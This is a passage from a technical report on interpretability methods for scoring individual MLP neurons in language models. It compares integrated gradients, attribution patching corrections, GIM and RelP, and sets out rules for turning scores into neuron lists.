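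If all the neurons in a layer move at once, their scores divide up the effect of resetting the whole layer. A neuron's score is not the effect of resetting that neuron alone, although Dai and colleagues describe their score as the probability change that the neuron itself causes. A neuron with a high score may have no effect when ablated alone, as in the first row of the table above.

The layer-by-layer path also misses redundancy between layers. If h₁ and h₂ were in different layers and neither depended on the other, resetting one layer would leave the other neuron active, and both would score 0. Conductance and IG-inputs can detect this redundancy because changing the inputs changes every layer.

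Anyone who publishes IG scores for neurons should therefore state which neurons moved together. A reader with only the code can check this by resetting the whole layer in one forward pass. If the neurons moved together, their scores should add up to the resulting change in the target.

### Steps, error and cost

In practice, a sum over n points approximates the integral. The formulas above take the gradient at the end of each step, so with one step they reduce to activation times gradient. When the output saturates, the slope is lowest near the end of the path, so the sum is too small. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

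For a sense of scale, take the earlier example in which a neuron contributes 4 to a logit difference of 6 between two possible tokens. Setting this neuron to zero lowers the right token's probability by 0.1167. Path sums give these estimates:

| Gradient evaluations | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at the actual value | 0.0099 | −92% |
| 10, at the ends of the steps | 0.0973 | −17% |
| 20, at the ends of the steps | 0.1067 | −9% |
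| 50, at the ends of the steps | 0.1127 | −3% |
| 10, at the middles of the steps | 0.1162 | −0.4% |

Here, moving ten points from the ends of the steps to the middles improves the estimate more than using five times as many points. Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, a documentation page for an attribution library, lists a default of 50 steps for integrated gradients with the Gauss–Legendre rule, which chooses the positions and weights of the points to integrate smooth curves accurately. (That function scores the model's inputs for their effect on a chosen neuron, and not the neuron for its effect on the output.)

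Real models are less smooth than this example. Arora and colleagues write that IG is noisy on deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately, citing a 2024 study by Makino and colleagues on the number of integration steps. Completeness provides a partial check, since the scores should add up to the actual change in the target. A large gap between the two means that the steps are too coarse, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum.

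IG costs more than a single gradient but much less than ablating every neuron. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the costs for one prompt in Llama-3.1-8B are roughly as follows, leaving out the passes that supply baseline values:

| Method | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 3 |
| Conductance or IG-inputs, ten steps | 30 |
| IG-activations, ten steps, one layer at a time | up to 960 |
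| Ablating each neuron across all positions | 458,752 |

The figure for IG-activations is an upper limit because the layers before the moving one need no recomputation.

The saving is also large for someone who wants the strength of every connection between two layers. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends integrated gradients (IG), drew the objection that IG must be slower than ablation, which is true for a single connection. But for all connections between two layers of d units each, ablation takes d² forward passes, while IG takes d forward and backward passes per step. With 1,000 units in each layer and ten steps, ablation takes a million forward passes and IG takes 10,000 forward and backward passes.

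Expected gradients reduce the computation further by evaluating the gradient at one random point on each path. The expected score is the same as for IG, and averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. For 300 prompt pairs, this takes 300 backward passes, compared with 3,000 for IG with ten steps per pair. *Matryoshka attribution* compared rankings of attention heads and whole MLP blocks on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Expected gradients ranked the components much as actual interventions did. The weaker gradient methods differed from these rankings mainly in where they placed the MLP blocks.

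Averaging the gradient adds nothing where the response is linear, because the slope is the same all along the path. Zhao and colleagues found roughly linear responses mainly for small shifts in single neurons. A joint path changes neurons together and by a large amount, so their results do not show that a single gradient would work as well as averaging. RelP instead alters a single backward pass. Arora and colleagues found better circuits with RelP than with ten-step IG in almost all settings.

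### The case for the axioms

There are many ways to divide an effect between neurons, and experiments alone do not settle which one is right. Supporters of IG therefore start from properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Apollo Research lists five, stated here for the influence of one layer's activations on a later quantity:

1. Implementation invariance: if two networks compute the same function, they get the same attributions.
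2. Completeness: the attributions add up to the quantity being explained, measured from the baseline.
3. Sensitivity: a variable that has no influence on the quantity gets zero.
4. Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their attributions.
5. Consistency under coordinate changes: if one rotates the layer's axes so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis gets all the credit.

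Potts's handout for Stanford CS224U, a course on natural language understanding, defines sensitivity differently. If two inputs differ in one feature and lead to different predictions, that feature must have a nonzero score. Input times gradient breaks this rule in the handout's example. IG satisfies it because, by completeness, the only feature that differs receives the whole change in the prediction.

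According to Apollo Research, Friedman proved in 2004 that any method with the first four properties must integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline on which no coordinate reverses direction, or take a weighted average over several such paths. The fifth property rules out every path except the straight line from the baseline to the activation vector. If a path departs from this line, one can rotate the axes and choose a function for which some other direction gets positive credit. No permitted path gives that direction negative credit, so averaging over paths cannot cancel the positive credit.

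This argument is weaker for neurons than for other parts of the network. Apollo Research motivates the fifth property by noting that hidden layers have no obvious preferred axes. That describes the residual stream well, but an MLP's hidden vector does have preferred axes. Without the fifth property, many other paths remain possible. The axioms also don't determine which units to use. Applying them to one layer gives a straight path through that layer's activations. Conductance instead follows a straight path through the inputs, along which the same neurons' activations may follow a curve.

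The choice of baseline is also an open question, and Apollo Research concedes that it has no principled answer. Dataset means are inconsistent across layers, because passing one layer's mean activation forward generally doesn't produce the next layer's mean activation. As a result, the attributions to a neuron don't sum to the change in its activation used to compute the next layer's scores. A zero baseline has the same problem with functions such as the sigmoid, which gives 0.5 for an input of 0. A gated MLP without bias terms avoids this inconsistency, because zero input gives zero neuron activations.

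Completeness is controversial. One commenter on the post doubted that any sensible method can satisfy it, and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, which may be far from anything the model normally computes. A reply defended completeness as normalisation, since scores without a fixed total hardly seem to be attributions. The table of two-neuron targets shows that this fixed total can force the scores to differ from the effects of ablating each neuron. Ablating either neuron of h₁ × h₂ lowers the output by 1, so the individual effects add up to 2, and a complete method has to give lower scores. For min(h₁ + h₂, 1), the individual effects add up to 0, and the method has to give higher scores. Shapley values, the standard way to divide a joint payoff in game theory, also give 0.5 to each neuron in both cases.

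### An impossibility theorem

In 2024 Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim published a theorem about this loss of information. According to *Matryoshka attribution*, the theorem shows that a complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to combine the same overall change with different local behaviour, a condition neural networks easily meet.

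A case with one neuron shows the mechanism. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual activation 1, and compare two possible targets:

- Target A is h, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Target B is 4h up to h = 0.5 and 3 − 2h beyond that. It climbs to 2 and then falls back to 1.

Both targets go from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give the neuron a score of 1 for both. But a slightly higher activation would raise A and lower B. If both targets are equally likely, the score doesn't help predict whether the output would rise or fall. With several neurons, if the target is a sum of separate functions, one for each neuron, replacing A with B in one neuron's term leaves every IG score unchanged, because IG is linear and gives irrelevant neurons a score of zero.

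The plain gradient gives the correct local slopes, 1 for A and −2 for B. It would be wrong for predicting an ablation, since activation times gradient gives −2 for B and the actual effect is 1. The theorem is therefore a reason to decide what to predict before choosing a score, rather than to prefer gradients in general.

The theorem also shows only what can happen, not how often it does. A trained model may contain few neurons that behave like B, and a ranking can be useful even when individual scores are misleading. When Arora and colleagues ablated all neurons outside the circuits they had selected with IG, the agreement behaviour remained, which is direct evidence that the ranking identified useful neurons in that setting.

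*Matryoshka attribution* freezes the model and trains only the scores, so that the model keeps its behaviour when only the top k components retain their original values. The paper gives two reasons why the theorem does not apply to this method. The first is that the method learns only an ordering, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing and the scores need not be complete. This is not very convincing alone, because one could also add a constant to every IG score, and the scores would be no more informative. The second reason, which the paper considers more substantive, is that the method directly optimises a loss that the user chooses, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

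The learned scores are still closely related to IG. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, their expected values match IG scores with the average subtracted and some parts of the path weighted more heavily. Any advantage over IG must come from the later steps, in which the current scores determine which components the method replaces. For a question about one neuron, though, resetting the neuron and rerunning the model is simpler and gives the exact answer for A, B or any other function.

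## Changing how gradients flow backward

Integrated gradients corrects a misleading gradient by measuring it at many points. Another approach uses a single point but changes how the backward pass carries derivatives through attention, normalisation and later MLPs. The forward pass stays the same, so the model's answers do not change. The modified rules are useful because later layers alone can cause an important neuron's ordinary gradient score to be near zero.

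### Saturated attention

An attention head scores each position by the dot product of the current position's query vector with that position's key vector. A softmax turns the scores into weights. When one position has nearly all the weight, the gradient of the weights with respect to the scores is close to zero.

Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two positions, and the correct position's score is higher by 6, which gives it a weight of σ(6) = 0.9975. On the counterfactual prompt the scores are equal and the weight is 0.5. Patching in the counterfactual key therefore lowers the weight by 0.4975. But the slope of σ at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the first-order estimate is a drop of 0.015, less than a thirtieth of the true value.

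Kramár and colleagues found this error in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in and a counterfactual that asks about Beijing. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Replacing many of these queries and keys greatly changed the attention weights, as saturation would predict. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key, then multiplies the change in attention weights by the target's gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

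The correction does not extend to neurons. A neuron can affect keys and queries in every later head, and recomputing all those softmaxes for each neuron would use up much of the compute that the gradient method saves. A neuron that acts by changing attention can therefore still score too low.

### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

A neuron's total effect on the target is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effects through later layers. These often have opposite signs, and when they nearly cancel, a small relative error in one can reduce the neuron's score to zero. For example, suppose a neuron directly adds 3.0 to the target and causes a later layer to subtract 2.8, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates that subtraction by about 7%, as 3.0 instead of 2.8, the neuron's score is 0.

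Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop. They run the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. For each neuron, they add up the absolute values of the L estimates and divide by L − 1, because the neuron gets no gradient when its own layer is dropped. In the example, the estimate is 3.0 when the responding layer is dropped and 0 otherwise. With 31 layers, the result is 3.0/30 = 0.1, which is half the true effect but keeps the neuron from falling to the bottom of the list.

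The neuron-level test used the same Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. Two of the three worst-missed neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. This is strong evidence of cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

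For a model with 32 layers, GradDrop adds 32 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 64 forward passes. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves this. GradDrop also helps less when scores are averaged over many prompt pairs, because whether two effects cancel depends on the pair. A neuron missed on one pair usually gets a reasonable score on others, so GradDrop may be unnecessary when averaging over hundreds of pairs.

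AtP*, which is attribution patching with both corrections, can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They set aside the top-scoring components and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any missed effect. The check depends on the effects of patching several components roughly adding up, so it could overlook two neurons that matter only together.

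### Self-repair

When one component is disabled, others sometimes compensate, which is called self-repair. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) summarises several known forms. Backup attention heads take over from disabled ones. Some MLP neurons, which McGrath and colleagues called erasure neurons, suppress signals from earlier layers, and suppress them less when they are weaker. Normalisation also contributes, because removing part of the residual stream shortens the vector, and rescaling then amplifies what remains.

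Edin and colleagues describe another form inside attention itself. If two positions hold the same information, reducing the attention score of one moves its weight to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. The gradient has the same blind spot. Let a_j be the attention score of position j, s_j its weight after the softmax, and g_j the derivative of the output logit z with respect to that weight. Then

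∂z/∂a_j = s_j · (g_j − Σ_k s_k g_k)

The sum is the attention-weighted average of g over all positions. If every position with substantial weight has about the same g, the average is about g_j, so the derivative is close to zero.

For example, if a head's attention weights on three positions are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and g is 1, 1 and 0 at those positions, the head contributes 0.98 to the logit. Removing the first position from the softmax lowers this by only 0.019, while removing the first two lowers it by 0.98. The derivative with respect to the first score is 0.49 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.0098. Backpropagation through this score multiplies the gradient of any neuron that acts through it by this small factor.

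In the backward pass, GIM (gradient interaction modifications) divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing the softmax weights, which makes the weights more even. In the example, the weights become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the derivative rises to about 0.042, or half that if one keeps the factor of 1/2 from differentiating the rescaled scores. The third position now has enough weight to pull the average away from 1, so the terms no longer nearly cancel. GIM also treats normalisation factors as constants and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two variables.

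GIM changes what the score estimates by deliberately giving more credit than a single ablation would support. In the example, the small derivative was roughly right about the effect of removing one position, and Kramár and colleagues' exact softmax correction would give the true effect, 0.019. Edin and colleagues defend the extra credit with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at once. Either shot would have been fatal, so neither made a difference alone, but both soldiers are responsible. They do not extend this credit to backups that only become active after an ablation. The argument is reasonable if the goal is to find every neuron that takes part in a computation, but the resulting scores should be tested by ablating groups of neurons, because a single ablation would make them look too high.

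In tests on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, GIM was usually the most accurate gradient method for scoring the tokens of a prompt. On a fact-checking dataset, removing the tokens GIM scored highest first lowered the output of Llama-3.2-1B by 62% on average, compared with 39% for input times gradient. When the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first, where a smaller drop is better, the output fell by 26% with GIM and 56% with input times gradient. For internal representations of the same model, GIM was clearly better in early layers, while integrated gradients had a slight advantage in middle and late ones. None of these tests scored individual neurons.

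The evidence that GIM works by counteracting self-repair is weaker. Freezing normalisation and halving gradients already gave a large improvement. The temperature change helped further in most models but sometimes worsened results in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Edin and colleagues could not establish why. They also acknowledge that a higher temperature affects the gradient in other ways, which could explain some of the gain.

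### RelP: fixed multipliers in the backward pass

RelP (relevance patching) goes further and stops the gradient from passing through attention weights. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) took its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes a model's output backward through the layers while keeping the total the same. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach concurrently and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons.

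For a Llama-style model, the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations. With a counterfactual baseline, do the same for the counterfactual prompt.
2. Run one backward pass from the target, treating part of each nonlinear operation as a constant, as in the table below.
3. Multiply each neuron's change in activation by the derivative that this pass gives it.

| Operation | Formula | Backward pass |
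|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (RMSNorm) | x_i / r, where r = √(ε + mean of x²) | r is constant |
| SiLU | z · σ(z) | σ(z) is constant |
| Attention | Σ_k A_k v_k | the attention weights A_k are constant |
| Gated product | SiLU(g) · u | both derivatives are halved |

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and v_k is the value vector, which holds the information that the head copies from position k. In code, one call freezes a quantity by detaching it from the gradient computation. All ablation tests still use the original model.

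The rule for a neuron's own SiLU has no effect on the neuron's score, because h comes after the SiLU. The rules affect the score through the layers between the neuron and the output. For a neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, only the final normalisation lies in between, so RelP and the ordinary gradient differ only in how they treat it.

#### Why fixed multipliers help with saturation

Freezing σ(z) replaces the local slope of the SiLU with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. At z = −3, the SiLU's output is −0.142 and its local slope is −0.088, so input times gradient gives +0.264, which has the wrong sign. The frozen multiplier is σ(−3) ≈ 0.047, and multiplying it by −3 gives the SiLU's exact output. A finely stepped integrated gradient from zero would give the same answer for this operation, because the average slope between 0 and z is also σ(z).

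The match holds only for a baseline of zero. If the counterfactual prompt gives z = 2, replacing −3 with 2 changes the output by 1.90, but the frozen multiplier gives 5 × 0.047 = 0.24. RelP with a counterfactual baseline is therefore an approximation, and it is not guaranteed to be better than an ordinary gradient for a particular neuron.

Doubling the residual stream leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the ordinary input-times-gradient scores for any normalised coordinate add up to about zero. For the vector (3, 4), the first normalised coordinate is 0.85, and the two inputs score 0.54 and −0.54. With the normalisation factor r frozen, they score 0.85 and 0. These scores add up to the output, but they miss a real effect of the second input: setting it to zero would shorten the vector and raise the first output to 1.41. RelP excludes this effect, a form of self-repair by normalisation,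 by design.

#### Deriving the half rule

Take one neuron in a gated MLP and freeze its SiLU multiplier at s = σ(g). Its activation is then

h = s · g · u, with g = Σ_i w_i x_i and u = Σ_i v_i x_i

where x is the MLP's input, w the neuron's gate row and v its up row. The derivative with respect to one input is

∂h/∂x_i = s · (u w_i + g v_i)

Multiplying by x_i and adding over all the inputs gives

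Σ_i x_i · ∂h/∂x_i = s · (u g + g u) = 2h

Each input counts twice, once through the gate and once through the up projection, so the inputs get twice the credit they should. Halving the gradient at the product restores the total to h. Without this correction, a path through three gated MLPs would count eight times.

The neuron from the start of the report, with a gate input of 2.0 and an up input of −1.5, shows the size of the error:

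| Backward pass | Total score of the inputs to h |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −5.91 |
| SiLU multiplier frozen | −5.28 |
| SiLU multiplier frozen, gradient halved | −2.64 |

The neuron's activation is −2.64, and removing the whole input would bring it to zero, so only the last total is right. Arora and colleagues use this result to show that RelP has the completeness property of integrated gradients without needing several steps. Their proof covers models without bias terms, such as Llama.

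The half rule gives the correct total but does not always predict the effect of ablating a single neuron. Suppose one earlier neuron supplies all of g and another supplies all of u. Removing either one sets h to zero, for an effect of −2.64, but RelP gives each neuron −1.32. A joint path splits h₁ × h₂ the same way. A ranking by RelP therefore underrates neurons that act through later gated MLPs relative to neurons that write directly to the output.

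The rule is also unnecessary in older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, whose plain MLPs have no gated product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues concede that choosing suitable rules for each architecture is extra work that the ordinary gradient does not require.

### What freezing attention loses

With fixed attention weights, RelP credits a neuron for the information that later heads copy, but not for influencing which words those heads attend to. For example, in the prompt "The athlete that the managers like", a head at the last word might give 0.9 of its weight to "athlete", which adds 1 to the logit difference per unit of weight, and 0.1 to "managers", which subtracts 1. The head then contributes 0.8. Suppose an earlier neuron marks "athlete" as the subject, and without that mark the head would split its weight equally between the two words. Removing the neuron lowers the logit difference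 by 0.8, but RelP gives it a score of zero for this path.

Subject–verb agreement may not reveal the problem, because the subject is always in the same position in the test templates. A neuron that marks the subject therefore has a similar activation in every sentence, and mean ablation probably leaves the mark in place. Omitting such neurons would matter more for tasks in which the model has to find the relevant word in ordinary text. An Anthropic update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes decomposing attention computations as a major missing piece of the company's earlier attribution method.

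One safeguard that takes little compute is to also calculate the ordinary gradient, which includes paths through attention weights, and add the neurons it ranks highest to the candidates for ablation. This would still miss neurons whose effect on attention is saturated.

### RelP against integrated gradients

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on the agreement benchmark in Llama-3.1-8B. About 200 neurons selected by RelP gave near-perfect sufficiency and necessity. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. RelP also produced better circuits from MLP outputs and the residual stream, and slightly better ones from the features of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. It did not improve results for residual-stream SAEs. The advantage for neurons also held on unpaired data.

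RelP's single modified gradient may do better than integrated gradients' average over ten because RelP changes how the gradient passes through all the later layers, while integrated gradients passes ordinary gradients through them at each step. The path had only ten steps, so a finer one might narrow the gap. The experiment does not show which of RelP's rules was responsible. Their combination may matter, since freezing normalisation and halving gradients helped much more together than separately in tests of GIM, although those tests scored input tokens rather than neurons.

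Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores and the effects of real activation patching, which is closer to a measure of accuracy. They used 100 prompt pairs from a task of choosing between two names, in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. The improvement for a single neuron is probably smaller too, because these numbers are for whole layer outputs, where a linear estimate can be further off.

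The same paper compared RelP with ten-step integrated gradients on agreement in Pythia-70M. The two methods found circuits of SAE features with similar sufficiency. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 "neurons" were needed to explain half of it. This count is hard to compare with the 200 neurons in Llama, because the setup followed earlier work that used coordinates of layer outputs as its neurons, and because the models differ greatly in size.

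### Direct or total effect

A stop-gradient makes the backward pass treat a quantity as a constant. RelP applies stop-gradients to attention weights and normalisation factors. Also applying them to the outputs of later MLPs removes every path from a neuron through other neurons, so the score estimates only the neuron's direct effect through the residual stream and attention. If those paths are kept, the score estimates the total effect.

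Arora and colleagues introduced this extra stop-gradient for scoring connections between neurons. If neuron A affects C only by changing B, the total effect of A on C is large even though the circuit needs no separate connection between them. Blocking the paths through intermediate MLPs leaves only the connections from A to B and from B to C. When candidate connections were ranked by direct effect, the top 10% achieved a sufficiency above 80%, better than with total effects or integrated gradients.

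The choice is less clear when scoring the neurons themselves. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses the stop-gradient here too, but argues that both options are biased. A direct-effect score underrates neurons that rely on later MLPs to process their output. A total-effect score can count one effect twice, once for an early neuron and again for the later neuron that passes it on.

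In the earlier cancellation example, a neuron has a direct effect of 3.0 and an indirect effect of −2.8, so ablating it alone shows a total effect of 0.2. In a sufficiency test, however, the later neurons that produce the −2.8 may be outside the selected set. They are then fixed at their mean values, so keeping the early neuron contributes 3.0. Direct effects can therefore be a better guide than total effects to small circuits in which most other neurons are ablated. They fail for a chain of neurons, because the first neuron in the chain may have no direct effect.

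*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tested how much the stop-gradient mattered in Pythia-1B by removing it and ranking the neurons again. It also compared its RelP ranking with rankings from eight-step integrated gradients and from a version of RelP that used a counterfactual baseline instead of zero.

| Change to the scoring method | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
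|---|---|---|
| Total instead of direct effect | 42 | 356 |
| Counterfactual instead of zero baseline | 50 | 944 |
| Integrated gradients instead of RelP | 44 | not reported |

Direct effects, total effects and integrated gradients each ranked all 18 neurons in the paper's final agreement circuit among the top 35. Further down the rankings, direct and total effects selected mostly different neurons, so the choice between them matters a great deal for a list of a thousand.

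Both long lists still worked when tested. The paper measures necessity as the share of the model's preference for the right verb that ablation removes, so higher is better. Together with the relevant attention heads, the top 1,024 neurons by direct effect had a necessity of 97.6% and a sufficiency of 98.7% at the end of training, compared with 94.9% on both measures for the top 1,024 by total effect. The first 16 neurons accounted for 51.7% of the neurons' contribution to necessity in the direct-effect list and 54.9% in the total-effect list. Large groups of neurons can evidently control the behaviour almost equally well while sharing only a third of their members, which suggests that a small shared core accounts for most of the effect.

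The agreement between RelP and integrated gradients also makes it unlikely that the top neurons are artefacts of RelP's frozen multipliers. But the comparison covers only one model and one behaviour that depends on very few neurons, and it doesn't test the half rule because Pythia uses plain MLPs. Integrated gradients took about two minutes for each checkpoint and token position, compared with 40 seconds for RelP.

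With a logit difference as the target, a direct-effect RelP score is exact once the attention weights, normalisation factors and later MLP outputs are fixed, because the logits then depend linearly on the neuron's activation. Any difference from a real ablation comes from holding those quantities fixed. Scores with and without the effects through later MLPs take two backward passes to compute, because blocking the gradient at the input of every MLP gives the direct effects for all layers at once. A large gap between a neuron's two scores means that later neurons either pass on its effect or counteract it, and ablating the neuron with and without those later neurons frozen would measure how much.

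## From scores to a list of neurons

Scoring every neuron at every position of 300 five-token prompts in Llama-3.1-8B gives about 688 million scores. To reduce these to a list of, say, 200 neurons, a researcher needs a rule for combining scores across positions and prompts, and another for where to cut off the list.

### Signed and absolute averages

Suppose three neurons have these scores on four prompts:

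| Neuron | Scores | Mean | Mean absolute score | Prompts with a score beyond ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 4 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| C | 2.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Neuron A comes last by mean score and first by mean absolute score. The mean score estimates how much ablating the neuron would lower the target on average. A's mean is zero because the falls and rises cancel. The mean absolute score estimates how far ablation would typically move the target in either direction. The count in the last column shows how often the neuron matters, and it distinguishes C, which matters a great deal on one prompt, from the other two neurons.

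A's pattern can have different causes. The neuron may always favor "are" over "is", an effect that the signed mean correctly cancels on a balanced set of agreement sentences. But a neuron that matches the verb to the nearest noun could produce the same scores, because it helps when that noun matches the subject in number and hurts when it does not. The signed mean removes this neuron too, although it may explain many of the model's errors.

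The way scores are averaged over prompts should match the metric used in the later test. Arora and colleagues average signed scores over their training pairs, and their sufficiency test averages a signed logit difference. Shilov and colleagues take the absolute value of the score on each prompt and test with the KL divergence, which rises whichever way the prediction changes.

Absolute values also prevent noise from cancelling. If a neuron's scores are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, its mean absolute score will be about 0.4 regardless of the number of prompts, while its signed mean over 300 prompts will usually be within 0.06 of zero. Ranking by mean absolute score therefore favours neurons with variable scores, and adding prompts does not correct this.

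In a necessity test, ablating neurons with positive and negative scores together can hide the effect of the positive ones, because the effects partly cancel. If three neurons in one layer score +1.0, +0.8 and −0.9, ablating all three lowers the target by an estimated 0.9, but ablating only the two positive ones lowers it by an estimated 1.8. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour should therefore select only positive scores. A description of everything that affects the behaviour should include both signs and report them separately.

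### Adding over positions

A useful rule is to add signed scores over everything the test will ablate in a single run, and only then take absolute values. For a neuron ablated throughout the prompt, this means first adding its scores over all positions. Each prompt has its own run, so one can take the absolute value of each prompt's total before combining prompts.

Summing a neuron's scores across positions can change its rank. In the top scores that Arora and colleagues publish for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 scores 0.151 at the subject noun, 0.037 at the preposition and 0.091 at the second noun. Its best score ranks 15th among neuron-and-position pairs, but its sum of 0.279 ranks third among neurons.

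### Averaging before or after selection

One can average scores over prompts and then apply a cutoff, or apply a cutoff for each prompt and then combine the lists. Averaging first can lose neurons that matter on only some prompts, like neuron C. In a set of 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 28 whose score averaged 3.67% (presumably of the target) when the answer ended in 2, and 0.00% otherwise. Exactly a tenth of the answers end in 2, so the overall average is about 0.37%. A cutoff of 0.5% would keep the neuron on those problems but drop it from the averaged list.

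They found this neuron by grouping the problems by the last digit of the answer and measuring how well each neuron's score separated one group from the rest. For this neuron, a random problem with an answer ending in 2 had a higher score than a random other problem 99.8% of the time. This method works well when researchers can guess which property matters. Otherwise, they can count how many prompts each neuron is selected on and look separately at neurons with high scores on only a few.

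### Where to cut

A global top k, which takes the highest scores from anywhere in the model, tends to favour late layers, where a neuron's output reaches the logits in few steps. In the published scores for "The secretaries near the cars", the 14 highest all belong to neurons at the second noun, in layers 21 to 31. The neurons that represent the subject's number are in earlier layers and have lower scores, so a short global list would show how the model chooses the verb form but not where the number came from. The bias is weaker for neurons than for other units. Arora and colleagues found neuron scores spread fairly evenly over the layers, whereas the top scores for MLP output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

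Selecting the top k neurons in every layer guarantees that early layers appear in the list. Shilov and colleagues take five neurons from each of the first 30 layers, so every prompt contributes 150. This suits a search for groups that span several layers, but it includes five neurons from a layer even when that layer does nothing for the prompt, and it omits important neurons when a layer has more than five. Feucht and colleagues, for example, had used another method to identify 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition. A quota of five cannot include most of them on any single prompt. When Shilov and colleagues instead ranked that layer's neurons by mean absolute score over 256 addition prompts, the top 40 included 17 of the 28. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of 15 known neurons.

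They left out the last two layers because scores there were spread over many neurons, even on single prompts. In a study of subject-verb agreement, leaving out those layers would discard four of the five highest-scoring neurons for "The secretaries near the cars".

A threshold relative to the output lets the list's length vary with the prompt. In their study of questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the target, the sum of the top five logits. For the question about the state containing Dallas, this gave 257 neurons. The paper's formula keeps only neurons with positive scores, but its tables for addition include scores as low as −1.91%, so the code presumably compares absolute values.

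This rule favors whichever layers have the highest scores, as a global top k does. It also depends on the target being large and positive. If the top five logits are all around −100, as can happen in GPT-2, they sum to −500, the cutoff becomes −2.5, and nearly every neuron passes. A logit difference close to zero also makes the cutoff meaninglessly low. Dividing each score by the sum of all absolute scores on the prompt avoids the problems with negative and near-zero targets.

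| Rule | Length of the list | Effect on layers |
|---|---|---|
| Global top k | Fixed | Usually favours late layers |
| Top k in every layer | Fixed for each layer | Includes weak neurons from unimportant layers and caps important ones |
| Share of the output | Varies with the prompt | Same preference as the scores |

### Neurons that score highly on almost everything

Some neurons rank near the top for nearly any prompt. Shilov and colleagues call a neuron "always on" if it is among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. They found 17 such neurons and removed them from the groups they had discovered. Arora and colleagues manually excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset at many token positions. Shilov and colleagues name four always-on neurons in an example covering six layers, and three of these (in layers 2, 5 and 13) are also on Arora and colleagues' list. The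 two studies used different versions of Llama-3.1-8B (base and chat, respectively), so these neurons are probably a lasting feature of the model rather than an accident of one dataset.

Always-on neurons still matter. Shilov and colleagues leave them intact in their sufficiency tests, which measure what a group of neurons adds to the components that every prediction uses. A paper that excludes always-on neurons from its list should therefore state whether its ablations also remove them.

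A frequency cutoff only makes sense on varied text. In a dataset of only agreement sentences, the neurons that carry out agreement would also be selected on far more than 20% of prompts, so the filter would remove the neurons the search is meant to find. Measuring frequency on unrelated text, then excluding the neurons above the cutoff from the task's list, avoids this problem.

Common neurons also distort searches for neurons that work together. Two neurons each selected on 30% of a million prompts will appear together on about 90,000 of them by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore link two neurons only if they appear together at least eight standard deviations more often than their individual frequencies predict. For two neurons each selected on 1% of the prompts, chance predicts about 100 joint appearances with a standard deviation of about 10, so 200 would be enough to link them.

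Down-weighting is gentler than exclusion. QRNCA, the method from *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (published at AAAI in 2025), adapts a formula that search engines use to discount common words. It multiplies a neuron's score by

log(number of questions / (1 + number of questions that select the neuron))

With 100 questions, the formula multiplies a neuron's score by log(20), or about 3.0, if the neuron is selected for four of them, and by zero if it is selected for 99. As with a frequency cutoff, the questions have to come from different subjects, or the formula will penalise neurons that questions on the same subject have in common.

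#### Keeping what paraphrases share

The refinement step for knowledge neurons is meant to remove neurons that score highly because of a prompt's wording rather than the fact it asks about. Dai and colleagues took several phrasings of each fact from the existing ParaRel dataset. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed on more than 70% of the phrasings, or at least seven if there were nine.

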